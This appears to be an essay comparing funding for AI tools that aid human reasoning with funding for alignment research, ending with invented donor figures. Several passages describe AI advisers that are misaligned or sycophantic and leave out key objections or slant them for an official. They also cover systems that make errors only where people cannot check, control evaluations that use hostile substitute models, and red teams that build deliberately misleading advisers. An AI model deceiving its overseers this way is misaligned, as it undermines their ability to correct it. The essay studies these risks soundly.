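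Douglas goes much further in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*. He thinks there may be a level of collective reasoning and coordination at which a society could eliminate most of the risk of destroying itself. Such a society could put off the alignment problem for as long as it needed to, so he suggests that massively improving collective reasoning might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment.

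Douglas acknowledges that the necessary level could be very high, and that adoption could be hardest in international negotiations and democratic oversight. Governments might need more power to stop dangerous projects, while voters would need more power to restrain governments. He also expects a "civilizational alignment problem", because institutions can drift from their purposes much as AI systems can. His readers raised further difficulties:

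- Better tools might produce a few well-organised factions, each wrong about something important and hostile to the rest.
- A society could be good at cooperating and still fail to understand a danger in time.
- AI might advance too quickly for the tools to spread.

Douglas agreed that the plan would fail if AI advanced very fast. But he thought people were far from making full use of the models that existed in 2025. More capable AI might be necessary for international coordination or for overseeing AI companies, but few people would have to adopt it.

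One reader imagined an AI that replaced the US Federal Reserve. If the AI pursued high employment and stable prices within the law as reliably as the Federal Reserve does, people would say its developers had solved alignment. The reader thought existing institutions were far better controlled than an equally powerful AI would be. This gives Douglas a reason to rely on institutions while alignment remains unsolved. It also suggests that a lot of alignment research would still be needed if society ever gave an AI such powers.

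The post on differential acceleration warns that AI skilled at political lobbying would mainly help the companies with the most computing power. The commenter who builds philosophical training data suggested AI that can judge whether a pause in development is wise as a better target, because it would help whichever side was right. This distinction is useful to funders, although people would still have to trust the tool's answer.

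No existing tool comes close to the level Douglas has in mind. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and most evidence that forecasts influence governments is confidential. His claim that such tools are a priority therefore rests on what future ones might do. In his replies to readers, he claimed more modestly that this approach was not obviously harder than aligning powerful AI and would probably complement it.

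"Civic technology" is an accurate description of Community Notes and the Habermas Machine, but a poor one of debate or of help for people who rate AI answers, because developers can use both to train and check models. A tool that is civic technology might still reduce the danger from AI without changing any model, for example by helping an official decide to delay the release of a deceptive one.

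### Tools that inherit their models' faults

Suppose the official asks an AI tool to map the developer's case for releasing its new model, and the tool runs on an earlier model from the same developer. If that earlier model is misaligned, it could leave out the one objection that matters. If it is merely sycophantic, it might make the objections look weaker because the official hopes to approve the release. In both cases, the tool would mislead the person it was supposed to protect. The strategy would then seem to depend on trustworthy models, which alignment research is trying to produce.

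Forethought's writers accept much of this in their warning about epistemic misalignment. They add that a misaligned, power-seeking system would be worse, because it could choose errors that weaken human control and make them only where people cannot check.

Automated alignment research has a similar circularity problem. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* says that many AI companies mainly plan to automate safety research, and it summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's and John Wentworth's concerns as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want the AI's help because they do not know how to do the work, so they may be unable to train it well. Joe Carlsmith also examines how automation could fail in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, although he strongly favours using AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. Circularity is therefore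 a better reason to fund work whose results people can check for themselves than to move money from epistemic tools to automated alignment research.

The best reply is that a tool can be useful even if its model is untrustworthy, as long as people can catch the model's errors. Finnveden's adversarial forecasting experiment would test this directly by having a red team, playing the attacker, make some of the AI advisers as subtly misleading as it could.

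Finnveden compares this to control evaluations, in which researchers test safeguards by secretly replacing an AI system with one they have made hostile. In his experiment, the safeguard is the person's judgment. Researchers could extend it by giving one group an argument map or a display of quotations that runs on the misleading model, and another group the same model as an ordinary chatbot. If the first group resisted the deception better, the tool would have helped even though it ran on a misleading model.

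Finnveden thinks that if people could not detect the deception, a scheming AI could probably mislead them even about the near future, in rare, high-stakes situations that it could recognise. He also cites Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI systems to manipulate people, study the techniques they discover and learn to detect those techniques.

A good result would show only that people could resist a deceiver as skilled as the red team's. Participants who had been warned might also be more alert than an official on an ordinary day. The experiment would also produce an AI that was good at misleading people, so the researchers would have to guard it carefully.

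Experiments suggest that a tool's design matters a great deal. Lone advisers and AI verdicts misled many people, but when the AI was wrong, beginners who saw only quotations did about as well as people without help. The circularity objection is therefore strong against tools that give people a conclusion and weaker against tools that show their evidence or build a public record, although even these can hide what they leave out.

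The objection is strongest in philosophy and other fields where nobody can score the answers. In the comments on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Wei Dai asked why the article did not discuss trying to understand the nature of philosophy. A reply, apparently from one of its writers, said that the proposals were meant to help somewhat without solving that very difficult problem, and that a good outcome would still depend partly on luck. Dai then objected that the article did not mention this remaining risk, so the heads of AI companies could read it and press ahead without realising they were taking a risk.

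### The label and the next grant

If alignment research includes checking that AI systems do what people intend, debate, help for raters, and tests for flattery all qualify. A bot that corrects posts about politicians does not, and an argument map qualifies only when someone uses it to check an AI system.

Whether these tools count as alignment research is a limited guide to whether they deserve funding. The 2023 survey was originally going to cover only technical alignment, but its scope grew after people pointed out that this would exclude most of the field's work, including tests of what models can do. The survey also says that people misuse the word "alignment" because it is confusing and "attracts money and goodwill". Funders who rely on the label will encourage such misuse and could miss useful work that lacks it.

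80,000 Hours describes work on AI tools for strengthening human reasoning as "sometimes recommended" and says that readers might do even more good on one of its top priorities. In its view, a few hundred people could find out whether the field is promising, and more could join later if so. It favours projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to advance dangerous abilities, and that are more useful for good purposes than for bad ones. It acknowledges that Forethought's writers are more optimistic and that it may be underrating the field.

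This judgment is about the next few hundred people, so it does not imply that the tools matter less than alignment research overall. The first person to test whether officials can spot a deceptive adviser might contribute more than the thousandth person to study how models work internally, though the thousandth person to build a forecasting bot almost certainly would not.

### How fears about AI change the ranking

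Two donors can agree on all the evidence about the tools and still rank them differently because they fear different things. Suppose that Ana mainly fears a sudden takeover by a deceptive AI, while Ben mainly fears that people will gradually stop exercising their own judgment until they can no longer correct their mistakes. They agree on what another $10 million would achieve, in these invented figures:

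| Use of the next $10 million | Reduction in the risk of sudden takeover | Reduction in the risk from gradual loss of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Epistemic tools | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The reductions are relative, so a 1 percent reduction would turn a risk of 18 percent into 17.82 percent. Both donors put the total risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, but Ana divides it into 18 percent for sudden takeover and 2 percent for gradual loss of judgment, while Ben divides it into 4 and 16 percent. In percentage points, they would expect the money to reduce the total risk by these amounts:

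| Use of the next $10 million | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.182 | 0.056 |
| Epistemic tools | 0.070 | 0.140 |

Ana should fund alignment research, which she expects to do 2.6 times as much good as the tools. Ben should fund the tools, which he expects to do 2.5 times as much good as the research. Neither would have reason to think the other had misread the experiments. Someone who divided the 20 percent equally between the two dangers would find the two uses of the money equally good.

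New evidence could still change either donor's mind, though Ana would be harder to persuade. Suppose Finnveden's experiment showed that people could not resist a misleading adviser even with the best tools, and both donors lowered their estimates of the tools' effect on gradual loss of judgment from 0.8 to 0.2 percent. Ben's estimate for the tools would fall to 0.044 points, and he would switch to alignment research. Ana would switch to the tools only if she came to believe that they reduced the risk of sudden takeover by more than 0.9 percent, about three times as much as she had assumed. Evidence that officials had used a tool to catch a deceptive model before its release might persuade her of that, but better scores on election forecasts would not.
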